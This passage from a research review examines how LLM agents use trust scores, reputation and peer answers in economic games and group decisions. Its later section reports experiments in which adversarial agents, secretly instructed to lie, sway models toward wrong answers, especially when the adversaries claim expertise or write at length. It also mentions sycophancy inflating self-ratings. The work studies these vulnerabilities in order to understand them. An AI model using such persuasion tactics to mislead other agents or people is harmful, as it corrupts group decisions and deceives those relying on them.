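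The measures are also flawed. One investment question asks the trustor for a gift. In another, every dollar put into a shared project earns the trustor $2.50 whatever the trustee does, so investing requires no trust. Two questions differed only in their budgets, $10 and $100,000, yet the investments had a correlation of only 0.18. In the questionnaire, the trustee asks the questions about itself, such as "Do I behave in a consistent manner?" The researchers suspect that high ratings partly reflect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to say what pleases the listener. An agent's ratings of a peer might match its behaviour better if it gave them privately, after real dealings with that peer.

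### Predictions about strangers

A model's predictions of what others will do can also reveal its trust. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses predictions to find a model's prior, which is what the model expects of a trustee before it has any evidence. The imaginary good and bad ratings in the beta formula are also a prior of this kind, but a designer chooses them.

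The method starts with five past trust games in which trustors sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. The model is given the amounts the trustees returned and predicts the share a new trustee would return. A program then simulates five new games using the predicted share, and the model makes another prediction from those games alone. After enough repetitions, the original games no longer affect the predictions, which settle around the model's own expectation.

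Suppose a model's prior carries as much weight as seeing trustees return 37% of $25. The trustees in the five games receive $75 in total, so the model gives the games three quarters of the weight and its prior one quarter. If the first trustees returned 90%, the model will predict about 77%. After ten repetitions the average prediction will be about 40%.

Yan and colleagues applied the method to 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared the results with a meta-analysis of human trust games, in which trustees returned 37.2% on average, just above the break-even point of one third. GPT-4.1's predictions were the closest to the human pattern. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns, while the predictions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B fell into two separate clusters. The method estimates the centre of a model's expectations better than their spread. A model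 that reports its average guess each time, instead of a random draw from its beliefs, seems more certain than it is.

The predictions were also checked against behaviour by having GPT-4.1 play the trustee after seeing one earlier game. Predictions based on its elicited prior had a correlation of 0.82 with the amounts it returned. But the correlation was also 0.82 using the human prior, and 0.79 using a prior that treated every share as equally likely. The elicited prior gave the smallest average error, but most of the agreement seems to come from the earlier game.

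Differences in priors could still affect how models respond to trust scores. If a score of 0.35 means that a trustee will probably return 35%, it could raise the trust of a model whose prior was 25% and lower the trust of one whose prior was 45%. An experiment on trust scores therefore needs to measure what each model does without a score.

### Trust as reduced checking

People usually stop checking the work of someone they trust. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), a game theory study, defines trust as monitoring a partner less. In its models, strategies that don't always monitor a partner evolve in many repeated social dilemmas, and they promote cooperation when agents sometimes make mistakes.

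Checking is a useful measure of trust because an agent can weigh the penalty for checking against the risk of an error. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for a check that always catches an error, and 10 points for relying on a wrong answer. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 10%. An agent that says it is 95% sure of a partner but still checks is not acting on its stated trust.

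Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, built a game around this choice. Four agents are locked in a room and need a four-part password to escape. Each knows the answer to one part and, for the other parts, can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to check a part by solving that puzzle itself, or volunteer a full password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents who escape keep their remaining coins.

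Three of the agents run on the model that Chen is testing. The fourth, D, follows a script that determines when its answer is wrong. The others aren't told when D is wrong, so they have to infer it from conflicting answers or from the death of a volunteer. The agents play a series of games and carry a written summary from one to the next, but they never see a trust score. Chen also runs each model without the summary, so it has no memory of earlier games. Chen measures trust by how much less a model checks with the summary than without it, so that a naturally cautious model doesn't look distrustful.

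| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory, D always right | Change | With memory, D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

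The four larger models checked much less once they had a record of reliable play. The result for GPT-5.4 mini is uncertain because Chen's paper reports its drop as statistically significant in the main text and as not significant in the appendix. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

These figures count checks on all teammates, so they don't isolate trust in D. Without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only about 7% of its checks at D, so nearly all of its 85% drop in checks must have come from checking the other two agents, both copies of itself, less often. The model may have learned that the team's routine worked without forming any particular view of D.

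When D made an error in the first game, before it had any record, the models usually checked it more in later games than they otherwise would have. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking about as much as its memoryless copy. Chen describes a general pattern of delayed trust, but Sonnet made almost the same number of checks whether or not D had failed. When D instead played three reliable games and then failed twice, trust that had already formed broke down. Averaged over the games in which D was right, Opus made 2.51 checks per game instead of 1.33, and Sonnet made 2.87 instead of 2.20.

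The models also differed in whom they checked. After D's single early error, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28% at D, up from 3%. Opus and Sonnet kept the share at about a quarter, so they checked each of D's teammates about as much as D.

Trust recovered more slowly than it formed, and its recovery depended on when the errors occurred. When D failed in the first two games of eleven, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D in the games that D got right. When D failed in the first and fifth games, the share was 24%. Opus showed a smaller difference, 53% against 37%. The total number of checks was almost the same under both schedules, so the timing mainly affected which agents these models checked. The beta formula would give D a final score of 0.77 in both cases. Chen suggests that two errors in a row are easier to summarize as "D is unreliable" than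 two errors far apart.

Models that checked less did better in this game. GPT-5.1 earned the most coins under every schedule, and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the fewest. When D sometimes failed, 99% of Flash's deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. But the game penalises delay, and a task in which errors do much more harm than delay could easily favour Flash. The samples are also small, with five series of games per model for the reliable D and ten for each schedule of errors.

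Chen did not ask the agents to rate D, so the experiment doesn't compare stated trust with behaviour. A follow-up could easily do so by asking for a score after each game and testing whether it predicts the checks in the next one.

### An experiment that would isolate the number

None of these experiments shows what a trust score does on its own. To find out, an experimenter could keep a partner's true conduct fixed, choose the displayed score at random, and divide the trials into four arms. In the bakery example, agent A would see one of the following:

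| Arm | What A's prompt contains about B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No information about B's past |
| History | A list of B's last ten deliveries |
| Number | "Agent B, trust 0.82", with a sentence explaining the scale |
| Both | The list and the number |

B would follow a script, for instance delivering on time in eight cases out of ten. The displayed score would vary between, say, 0.1 and 0.9, independently of B's conduct. If A relies on B more when the score is higher, the score must be the cause, because B's behaviour and the rest of the prompt are the same.

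The main result would be how much A's behaviour changes for each 0.1 increase in the score. Comparing only the arms' averages could be misleading, because A might trust B more after high scores and less after low ones. These effects could cancel out, leaving the number arm with the same average as the arm with no information.

In the arm where A sees both the list and the random score, the two will often conflict. A might see eight punctual deliveries out of ten beside a trust score of 0.2. If A acts on the list, the score adds little once an agent has the evidence. If A acts on the score, a wrong or manipulated number could override a good record.

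Another control would show A an unrelated number, such as "route 0.82". This would reveal whether a model playing the trust game sends $8 after reading 0.82 simply because the number is in its prompt. The experimenter could also ask one copy of A to rate B and another copy to decide what to do, so that giving a rating doesn't influence the decision. Repeated rounds would show how quickly A's own experience with B outweighs a wrong score.

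No published study appears to have run all four arms, though an obscure one could exist. The closest is probably the reputation test by Jung and colleagues, which gives agents either no information about the opponent or both a score and a matching list of recent moves, but never only one of the two. Tewolde and colleagues compare a shorter history with a longer one but show no score. They found slightly more cooperation with the shorter history, so the arm with both could differ from the others partly because its prompt is longer. Xu and colleagues set scores by hand, but in their system the score also affects how strictly an agent guards its data.

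The missing experiment would not need to be large. If A relies on B 50% of the time when shown a low score and 60% when shown a high one, detecting the difference takes about 390 decisions at each score under the usual statistical standards. Jung and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each of their two groups of models.

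## Effects on cooperation

No published experiment isolates the effect of showing agents a numerical trust score, but several compare agents that have some form of reputation with agents that have none, and their results differ widely. In one study, reputation raises cooperation from 9% to 93% of decisions. In another, agents that can see one another's records get only about a third of what they could gain by cooperating. Earlier theoretical work on the conditions under which reputation should sustain cooperation helps explain the difference.

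### When a good reputation is worth its cost

In 1998, the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a rule called image scoring. Players meet in pairs, and one of them, the donor, can give up an amount *c* so that the other gains a larger amount *b*. A player's image score rises by one when it helps and falls by one when it refuses, and donors help only players whose scores are high enough. The "+3" in Jung and colleagues' prompts is a score of this kind.

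Suppose that helping costs 1 and is worth 2 to the recipient, that players are donors and recipients equally often, and that nobody meets the same partner twice. Everyone helps unless they know that the recipient has refused others, and *q* is the chance of knowing this. A cooperator pays 1 as a donor and receives 2 as a recipient, so it gains 1. A defector pays nothing and receives 2 whenever the donor doesn't know its record, which comes to 2(1 − *q*) on average. Defecting is therefore the worse choice only if *q* is above one half. For other costs and benefits, the condition is

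*q* > *c*/*b*.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 happens to give the same threshold. A defector gets 1 from partners who know its record and 5 from those who don't, so it averages 5 − 4*q*. This is less than the cooperator's 3 only if *q* is above one half.

With trust scores, a partner may also have the wrong information or ignore the right information. Agents then do better by cooperating only if the gap between how often partners help cooperators and how often they help defectors exceeds *c*/*b*. If agents refuse to help 70% of defectors but also mistakenly refuse 25% of cooperators, the gap is 0.45. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the gap must exceed 0.5, so agents still do better by defecting. Missing scores also narrow this gap. The Ethereum registry described earlier has fewer ratings than registered agents, so many of its agents may have no record that a partner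 could use.

Agents must also value future rewards enough for cooperation to last. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* proves that if a reward in the next round is worth γ times as much as the same reward now, cooperation can last when γ is at least *c*/*b*. If partners may also be unaware of an agent's record, *q*γ must exceed *c*/*b*. In the example, an agent with a γ of 0.8 would then need *q* to be above 0.625.

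Even when these conditions hold, cooperation is only one possible outcome. If no agent acts on reputations, a good reputation brings no benefit, so every agent does best by defecting.

### Whether a refusal was justified

Image scoring takes a point from any agent that refuses to help, whatever the reason. Suppose the florist's agent has turned away three businesses and now asks the bakery's agent for space in its van. If the bakery's agent refuses, it loses a point. The butcher's agent may then refuse to help the bakery and lose a point too. The bakery's agent can protect its score by carrying the flowers, but if every agent does this, the florist's agent is never punished for its refusals. Image scoring therefore gives agents that care about their scores a reason not to punish low scorers, even though scores matter only because of that punishment.

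Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, contrast image scoring, which is evolutionarily unstable, with two more stable rules that take the recipient's standing into account. The rules disagree only about how to treat a recipient who is already in bad standing:

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good |
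| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

Under simple standing, the bakery's agent can refuse to help the florist's agent without harming its own reputation. Under stern judging, it has to refuse, because helping a recipient with a bad reputation gives the helper a bad reputation too.

Both rules need more information than image scoring does. To decide whether the bakery's agent was right, the butcher's agent must know the florist's standing at the time, which depends on whom the florist's agent had refused, on their standing, and so on. Agents that work this out separately may reach different verdicts, and Wu cites a theoretical result that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable if agents' opinions of one another are statistically independent. A platform could avoid the disagreement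 by applying the rule itself and publishing a single score for each agent. For instance, it could deduct nothing from an agent that refuses a partner with a low score. This score would look the same as an image score in a prompt, so the prompt would have to explain the difference.

Learning to act well under rules for assigning reputations is difficult because the reward for an act comes later and from someone else. Lin and colleagues trained agents, which were not language models, to play against fixed populations that followed one of two such rules, simple standing or stern judging. Four existing training methods produced agents that treated all partners alike whenever the game required telling them apart. Agents trained with a new method, which accounts for how each act changes an agent's reputation and how others will respond, earned 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. A language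 model might be able to work out the same behaviour from a description of the game, without being trained on it.

### Cooperation in RepuNet

Ren and colleagues tested their RepuNet system with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, in three scenarios, each run five times. The first was the prisoner's dilemma. In the second, residents of a hot region decided whether to join an energy-saving programme and could change their minds after every five rounds of conversation. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, the amount doubled, and the trustee either divided it as promised or kept more for itself.

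The table shows the share of cooperative decisions over the last five rounds. In the full system, agents gossip and keep ratings of one another, each with a written verdict and a number.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Ratings without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip without ratings | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

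Ratings made a very large difference to cooperation in all three scenarios. Gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points when agents already had ratings. Without ratings, gossip seems to have helped in the prisoner's dilemma, but the results varied a lot between runs, and in the investment scenario the spread (±0.34) was larger than the average. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% without the reputation mechanism, but according to their table this happened only when they removed gossip as well.

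The effect seems to extend beyond GPT-4o mini. In the prisoner's dilemma, the full system raised cooperation from 0.10 to 0.95 with Qwen3 Plus and from 0.25 to 0.95 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Ren and colleagues described ten of the agents as altruistic and ten as self-interested, and some of the descriptions in the energy scenario were close to instructions. One resident, for example, was "eager to explore the possibility of enrolling" in the programme. These descriptions alone do not seem to explain the high cooperation. If all agents played equally often and the altruists always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, the self-interested agents must have cooperated in at least 86% of their decisions to bring the overall rate to 0.93. Without ratings or gossip, even the altruists can have cooperated at most 18% of the time. The altruists may still have been necessary, because their early cooperation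 gave them good reputations that the others could respond to. A run with twenty self-interested agents would have tested this.

The comparison also can't show which part of a rating mattered, because removing the ratings removes the numbers, the written verdicts and each agent's estimate of its own reputation all at once. It also removes the repeated instruction to judge others on their trustworthiness and willingness to help. An agent that reads the word "cooperate" after every encounter might cooperate more even if no agent ever saw a rating.

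About 90% of the gossip in the energy scenario was praise, and much of it may have been deserved, since 85% of the agents ended up joining the programme.

Gossip may have added little because agents could learn enough from their own encounters. Wu suggests the same explanation for a result with agents trained by trial and error. Fifteen agents played a prisoner's dilemma at tables of five, with new tables each round. Before each choice, an agent saw its own reputation and its opinions of the other four as numbers. The agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whether they shared their opinions with everyone or only within a limited distance. Agents without reputations learned to defect.

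Wu's result doesn't show that seeing the numbers makes agents cooperate, because Wu also adds each agent's own reputation, from −1 to 1, to its reward in every round. Defecting gains an agent exactly 1 point per round, whatever the others do, while falling from the best reputation to the worst lowers its reward by 2. The agents could therefore learn to cooperate for the bonus, even if none of them responded to the others' reputations.

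How widely agents shared their opinions mattered more in Wu's second game, in which ten agents gather apples that stop growing back in any area picked bare. Agents can temporarily remove one another with a beam. Each agent sees another in yellow if its opinion of that agent is neutral or good, and in red if it is bad. Without reputations, the agents learned to exhaust the supply and the average harvest fell to about 50 apples, compared with more than 110 with reputations. When all agents shared their opinions, the harvest was largest and the beams most often hit agents with bad reputations. But the apples were less evenly divided, perhaps because an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone and had little chance to recover.

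### Histories instead of scores

Tewolde and colleagues found a much weaker effect in CoopEval, their comparison of several ways to support cooperation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told every agent to maximise its own points and assigned no altruistic characters.

The agents played four social dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. In the public goods game, three players can contribute to a pot that grows by half and is then split equally, so a player gets back only half of its own contribution. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose prices from $2 to $5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money, and the other decides whether to share the returns.

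Tewolde and colleagues then added one of five mechanisms to each game:

- With first-order reputation, an agent meets a new partner in each round and sees what that partner did in its last three rounds.
- With higher-order reputation, it also sees what the partner's earlier partners had done in their own games, and so on back.
- With repetition, it keeps the same partner and sees their last three rounds together.
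- With mediation, players can hand their decision to a mediator that follows a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone has handed over their decision.
- With contracts, players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The averages are from the paper, and the other columns show its payoffs for each game, converted to the same scale.

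| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| First-order reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Higher-order reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

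These figures measure payoffs, not how often agents cooperated, and a single agent can earn a high payoff by exploiting others. But judging by the averages, reputation was clearly the least effective mechanism. It helped a lot in the trust game, somewhat in the prisoner's dilemma, and not at all in the traveller's dilemma.

The incentives could have supported cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains 1 point. If later partners respond by defecting for the three rounds in which the act is visible, the defector loses 1 point in each. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points, almost twice the gain. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that every mechanism they tested can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, if the game is likely enough to continue and the records go back far enough.

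The agents instead seem not to have rewarded cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, as the theory requires, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. By the earlier condition, if agents help defectors 10% of the time, they must help cooperators more than 60% of the time for cooperation to have the higher payoff in this prisoner's dilemma, assuming each act affects only one later meeting.

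The agents' written reasoning is consistent with these results. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify it and found that agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of decisions under reputation. Agents occasionally gave reciprocity as a reason when they kept the same partner, but not when they saw a stranger's record. The models seem to find it easier to repay another agent for how it treated them than for how it treated others.

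A test with a different incentive supports this. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice for a player who expects the other to cooperate. First-order reputation raised the average payoff in this game from 3.67 to 4.96 out of 5, so the models could evidently use a record to predict what a partner would do. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, expecting a partner to cooperate makes defecting more tempting, as the calculation with 0.82 at the start showed.

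Higher-order reputation did slightly worse than first-order reputation in three of the games and much worse in the trust game, where the average payoff fell from 8.0 to 6.6 points. Theory also suggests that it should do better, because it lets agents recognise a justified refusal. The agents may have found the longer records hard to use. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was also higher with shorter histories, and Tewolde and colleagues cite evidence that people, too, tend to judge others by what they did and ignore whom they did it to. An agent that stops trying to use a long record may defect because that is the safer choice.

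Two features of CoopEval make its results harder to apply to other settings. The groups mixed stronger and weaker models, and a few defectors can spoil the records of everyone they meet. Tewolde and colleagues simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to models that earned more, and the average for repeated games rose from 0.59 to 0.99. They could not run this simulation for reputation, because partners change in every round, so reputation may be able to do better than its 0.32. The agents also saw only lists of actions, which they had to interpret themselves, with no scores or verdicts.

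### Written verdicts

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, agents play a donation game like Nowak and Sigmund's, in which no pair meets twice. After each round, the recipient publishes a message judging what the donor did, in one of five tones that range from praise to criticism. Every agent can read all the messages, but none sees a trust score. The researchers told the agents to pursue their own long-term interest and did not add any altruists.

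The table shows how often the agents chose to help when they believed the game would continue indefinitely. The researchers repeated each test five times, with models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 |
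| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Gossip increased cooperation in every model, and six of the eight went from never helping to helping most of the time. The three lowest results with gossip have large standard errors (0.16 to 0.24) because results varied widely between runs. The games were also short. An agent that always refused ended with an image score of −4, so each agent made only four decisions as a donor. The experiment therefore shows that gossip can start cooperation among self-interested agents, but provides little evidence about whether that cooperation would last.

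The researchers also told agents in some games when the game would end, in which case selfish players should defect throughout. The models that the paper classes as reasoning models mostly defected, even with gossip, while some chat models kept helping. When the game had no known end, cooperation generally increased with the value of future rewards, especially in the reasoning models. These models apparently cooperated because it benefited them, which makes them more predictable but means that they may stop cooperating when the incentive disappears.

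The models' notes fit this difference in behaviour, although a model's notes do not always show why it acted. The DeepSeek reasoning model wrote that helping would build a reputation that later donors would reward. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about what it would immediately lose by helping and that this recipient could never return the help. It overlooked what other agents might do after reading the gossip.

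The models also gossiped differently. Nearly all praised donors that helped, but when a donor refused, the reasoning models mostly criticized it, while the chat models mostly made neutral comments. A neutral comment is a weak punishment because a later donor may not realize that the refusal was wrong. Criticism did have an effect. When the researchers added an agent that always refused and never commented on others, the rest helped it less and less as reports of its conduct accumulated.

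### Numbers against words

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* includes the most direct comparison of numbers and words in these experiments. The researchers replaced the written messages with a single digit, 1 or 0, and left the rest of the system unchanged. In one version they told the agents that 1 was positive and 0 was negative, and in the other they let the agents work out a meaning.

Cooperation dropped sharply when the scores had no agreed meaning. When they had one, several models still cooperated less than they did with written gossip, though others apparently cooperated about as much. A number can therefore support cooperation in some models, provided that someone explains what it means. This is a reason to prefer prompts like those of Sarker and colleagues, which describe what a score near 0 or 1 means about a party's conduct, to prompts that give only "trust 0.82".

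Written comments may have an advantage over numerical scores because they can give a reason. A recipient can write that the donor refused to help but that the recipient had itself refused others earlier, so later readers can excuse the donor, as they would under simple standing. A score of 0 for that refusal looks the same as a 0 for cheating an honest partner. Numerical scores are therefore likely to reproduce the weakness of image scoring unless the agents giving them already take standing into account.

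Words also express approval or disapproval more openly than scores do. An agent that reads "this donor let us all down" learns both what one donor did and how the group expects donors to behave. However, the researchers chose the tones, so their instructions may have suggested that refusing deserved criticism.

A digit about a single act is also much cruder than a trust score. It has no scale, does not combine evidence from several encounters, and does not show how certain the rater is. The result is therefore weak evidence of how agents would respond to a well-explained score based on forty ratings. RepuNet's ratings are closer to such a score, but the number always appears with a written verdict, and only something like the four-arm experiment could show whether the number has any effect beyond the verdict's.

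### Why the results differ

Altruistic agents can't be essential to cooperation, even though they are the most obvious difference between RepuNet and CoopEval. The agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* had instructions as self-interested as those in CoopEval, yet most of them cooperated far more than CoopEval's did.

The age of the models explains some of the difference. Without any mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the CoopEval games, while the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o mini was also the only model in the gossip study that helped often without gossip. Older models may therefore need less encouragement to cooperate. Age can't be the whole explanation either, since DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini never helped without gossip and almost always helped with it. The newest models in the three studies date from late 2025. A model that reasons better about its incentives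 could cooperate more or less than they did, depending on the game.

Partner choice probably matters more. An agent in RepuNet can cut its connection to a peer whose reputation it dislikes, so a bad reputation has immediate consequences. Over time, the cooperators formed dense clusters and left the defectors isolated. Partner choice also avoids the problem with image scoring, because an agent can refuse to play with a defector without defecting itself and damaging its own reputation. In CoopEval, agents had to play with whomever they met and could punish a defector only by defecting. However, partner choice is not strictly necessary, because the agents in the gossip study cooperated without it.

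The form of the signal is a likely reason CoopEval and the gossip study got different results. In CoopEval, an agent has to infer from a list of moves whether its partner deserves help. In the gossip study, a witness has already made that judgment, and every agent reads the same verdict. This could also explain why more context helped in only one of the studies. An agent can easily use a sentence saying that a refusal was justified, but it needs several steps to work that out from records.

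A public verdict also reaches more agents. Agents in RepuNet gossip to one chosen listener at a time, and gossip without ratings brought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to only 0.46. The same model, GPT-4o mini, reached 0.99 in a game where every message was public. The games and instructions differ too much for a strict comparison, but the difference is in the direction Nowak and Sigmund's condition predicts, since *q* is much higher when everyone can read the gossip.

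The two studies with self-interested agents differ, though, on whether agents cooperate more when the future matters more. In the gossip study, agents generally helped more when later rewards counted for more, as theory predicts. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when the game was less likely to continue. No one has explained the difference, but one possibility is that agents reason about their incentives only when they can see how reputation will affect them. The gossip study made this easier by giving agents regular opportunities to reflect and, in some versions, by telling them that cooperation could be an equilibrium. Removing either aid hurt some of the weaker models, but the aids did not account for most of the cooperation.

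A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. The same models would play the same donation game with the same instructions, but one group would see a list of past actions, another a written verdict on those actions, and a third an explained score calculated from them. If the verdict and the score both increased cooperation much more than the list did, that would suggest the agents have trouble interpreting evidence, and a platform could help by interpreting it for them. If only the verdict did, a platform that shows scores would also need to publish the reasons for them.

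## Deference to highly rated agents

In a social dilemma, a trust score helps an agent predict whether a partner will cooperate. When agents try to establish a fact together, a score can also suggest whose answer is more likely to be right. Suppose the florist's agent says the northern bridge is closed, while the butcher's, grocer's and chemist's agents say it is open. The bakery's agent cannot check, and its prompt gives the florist's agent a trust score of 0.9 and the other three 0.6 each.

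### Weighting answers by accuracy

If each score states how often that agent is right about this kind of question, the bakery's agent should believe the florist's. In 1982, the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the most accurate way to combine independent votes between two options. Each vote gets a weight of

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the voter's accuracy. These weights are called log-odds. An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of 0. One that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other option.

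The florist's agent has a weight of 2.20, and the three dissenters have a combined weight of 1.22. If the bridge seemed equally likely to be open or closed beforehand, the odds that it is closed are 9/1.5³, or about 2.67 to 1, which is a 73% chance. It would take six dissenters rated 0.6 to outweigh the florist's agent.

A model could easily get this wrong by adding up the scores themselves. The dissenters' scores sum to 1.8, twice the florist's 0.9, so the bakery's agent would side with the majority. Using the raw share of good ratings as *p* would give infinite weight to an agent whose only rating is good, a problem the beta formula avoids.

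Deference can therefore be the right policy, but only if the score reflects how accurate the agent is on the question at hand. If the florist's agent earned its score of 0.9 by delivering on time and is right about roads only 60% of the time, the chance that the bridge is closed is 31%.

The votes also have to be independent. If all three dissenters read the same traffic page, they count as only one vote, which raises the chance that the bridge is closed from 73% to 86%. Language model agents are especially likely to share errors, since many run on the same model. The bakery's agent should also consider its own evidence. If it had put the chance of a closure at only 20% beforehand, the four votes should raise this to 40%.

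Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many options, because agents that err independently will rarely pick the same wrong answer. Suppose there are ten options and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. If three agents rated 0.6 agree on one answer and an agent rated 0.9 gives another, the higher-rated agent has only a 3% chance of being right. So an agent that follows a majority may be acting rationally, even if the majority is wrong.

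### Conformity and perceived expertise

Language models also follow peers that have no trust scores. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent decide after reading the answers and reasons of five peers. Some peers were adversaries secretly instructed to argue for the same wrong answer. The deciding agent saw each peer only as a numbered agent, with no trust score, label or history.

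The table shows how often the deciding agent correctly answered questions about short stories involving people of different races. Half of the questions can be answered from the story, and the right answer to the rest is "unknown". The adversaries all ran on GPT-4o.

| Adversaries among the five peers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer in the story | 99% | 99% | 98% | 79% | 60% | 52% |
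| GPT-4o, answer unknown | 99% | 99% | 99% | 88% | 47% | 24% |
| o4-mini, answer in the story | 99% | 99% | 99% | 88% | 83% | 72% |
| o4-mini, answer unknown | 99% | 99% | 99% | 67% | 55% | 28% |

Both models resisted a minority of peers but deferred to a majority. This would be reasonable if the peers were honest and the agent couldn't tell who was right, but an agent doesn't need its peers when it can find the answer in the story. On questions whose answers were in the story, o4-mini, a reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o but still got more than a quarter wrong when all five peers lied.

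The instructions probably explain some of the conformity. The deciding agent had instructions to choose its answer based on the other agents' responses and not to explain its choice. An agent instructed to solve the problem itself and treat its peers as advisers might conform less.

Ko and colleagues also tested what they call perceived expertise by changing the model behind the adversaries. The deciding agent wasn't told which model its peers ran on, so it could judge their ability only from what they wrote. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-option exam questions, a Qwen2.5 7B agent facing three adversaries was right 30% of the time when they ran on the same model and 23% when they ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. When the deciding agent ran on the 14B model, replacing three 14B adversaries with 7B ones raised its accuracy from 31% to 37%.

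More capable models seem to lie more persuasively, but capability isn't the only factor. GPT-4o is generally more capable than Qwen2.5 14B, yet it misled the 7B agent slightly less on MMLU-Pro, leaving its accuracy at 25%. Ko and colleagues suggest that models are more easily persuaded by arguments from their own model family, perhaps because the style is familiar.

A single adversary also did more damage when it wrote more. On the story questions that contain the answer, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower when the adversary wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. In another test, three adversaries presented themselves as experienced and trustworthy experts, in effect giving themselves high trust scores. This further reduced the 14B model's accuracy in every MMLU-Pro subject area but had little effect on the 7B model.

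### Trust built on past agreement

Agents can also judge their peers by past interactions. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) introduces KAIROS, a simulated quiz in which a model sees its peers' answers to earlier questions and then their answers to the current one. The researchers vary how often each peer agreed with the model in the past, from 0% to 100% of the time, and call this percentage the trust level. The model sees the history but not the percentage.

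The five models tested were versions of Qwen and Llama with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers recorded how often a model kept an answer it had got right on its own and how often it corrected one it had got wrong. When peers contradicted the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, it kept fewer of its right answers as the trust level rose from 0 to 100. The share fell from 67.5% to 54.0% in the harder of two conditions and from 73.6% to 51.2% in the easier one.

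Higher trust also helped the model correct its mistakes, but only slightly. In the easier condition, the share of wrong answers it corrected rose by 5.4 points, from 67.1% to 72.5%, while its accuracy on questions it had initially got right fell by 22.4 points. By these figures, the higher trust level would improve overall accuracy only for a model that initially answered less than about 19% of questions correctly.

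Past agreement is a poor reason to defer to a peer. A peer that has always agreed with an agent has been right exactly as often as that agent, so if they now disagree, the peer's record gives the agent no reason to prefer the peer's answer. If agents score peers by how often those peers agree with them, the scores could reward similarity and mislead anyone who reads them as measures of accuracy.

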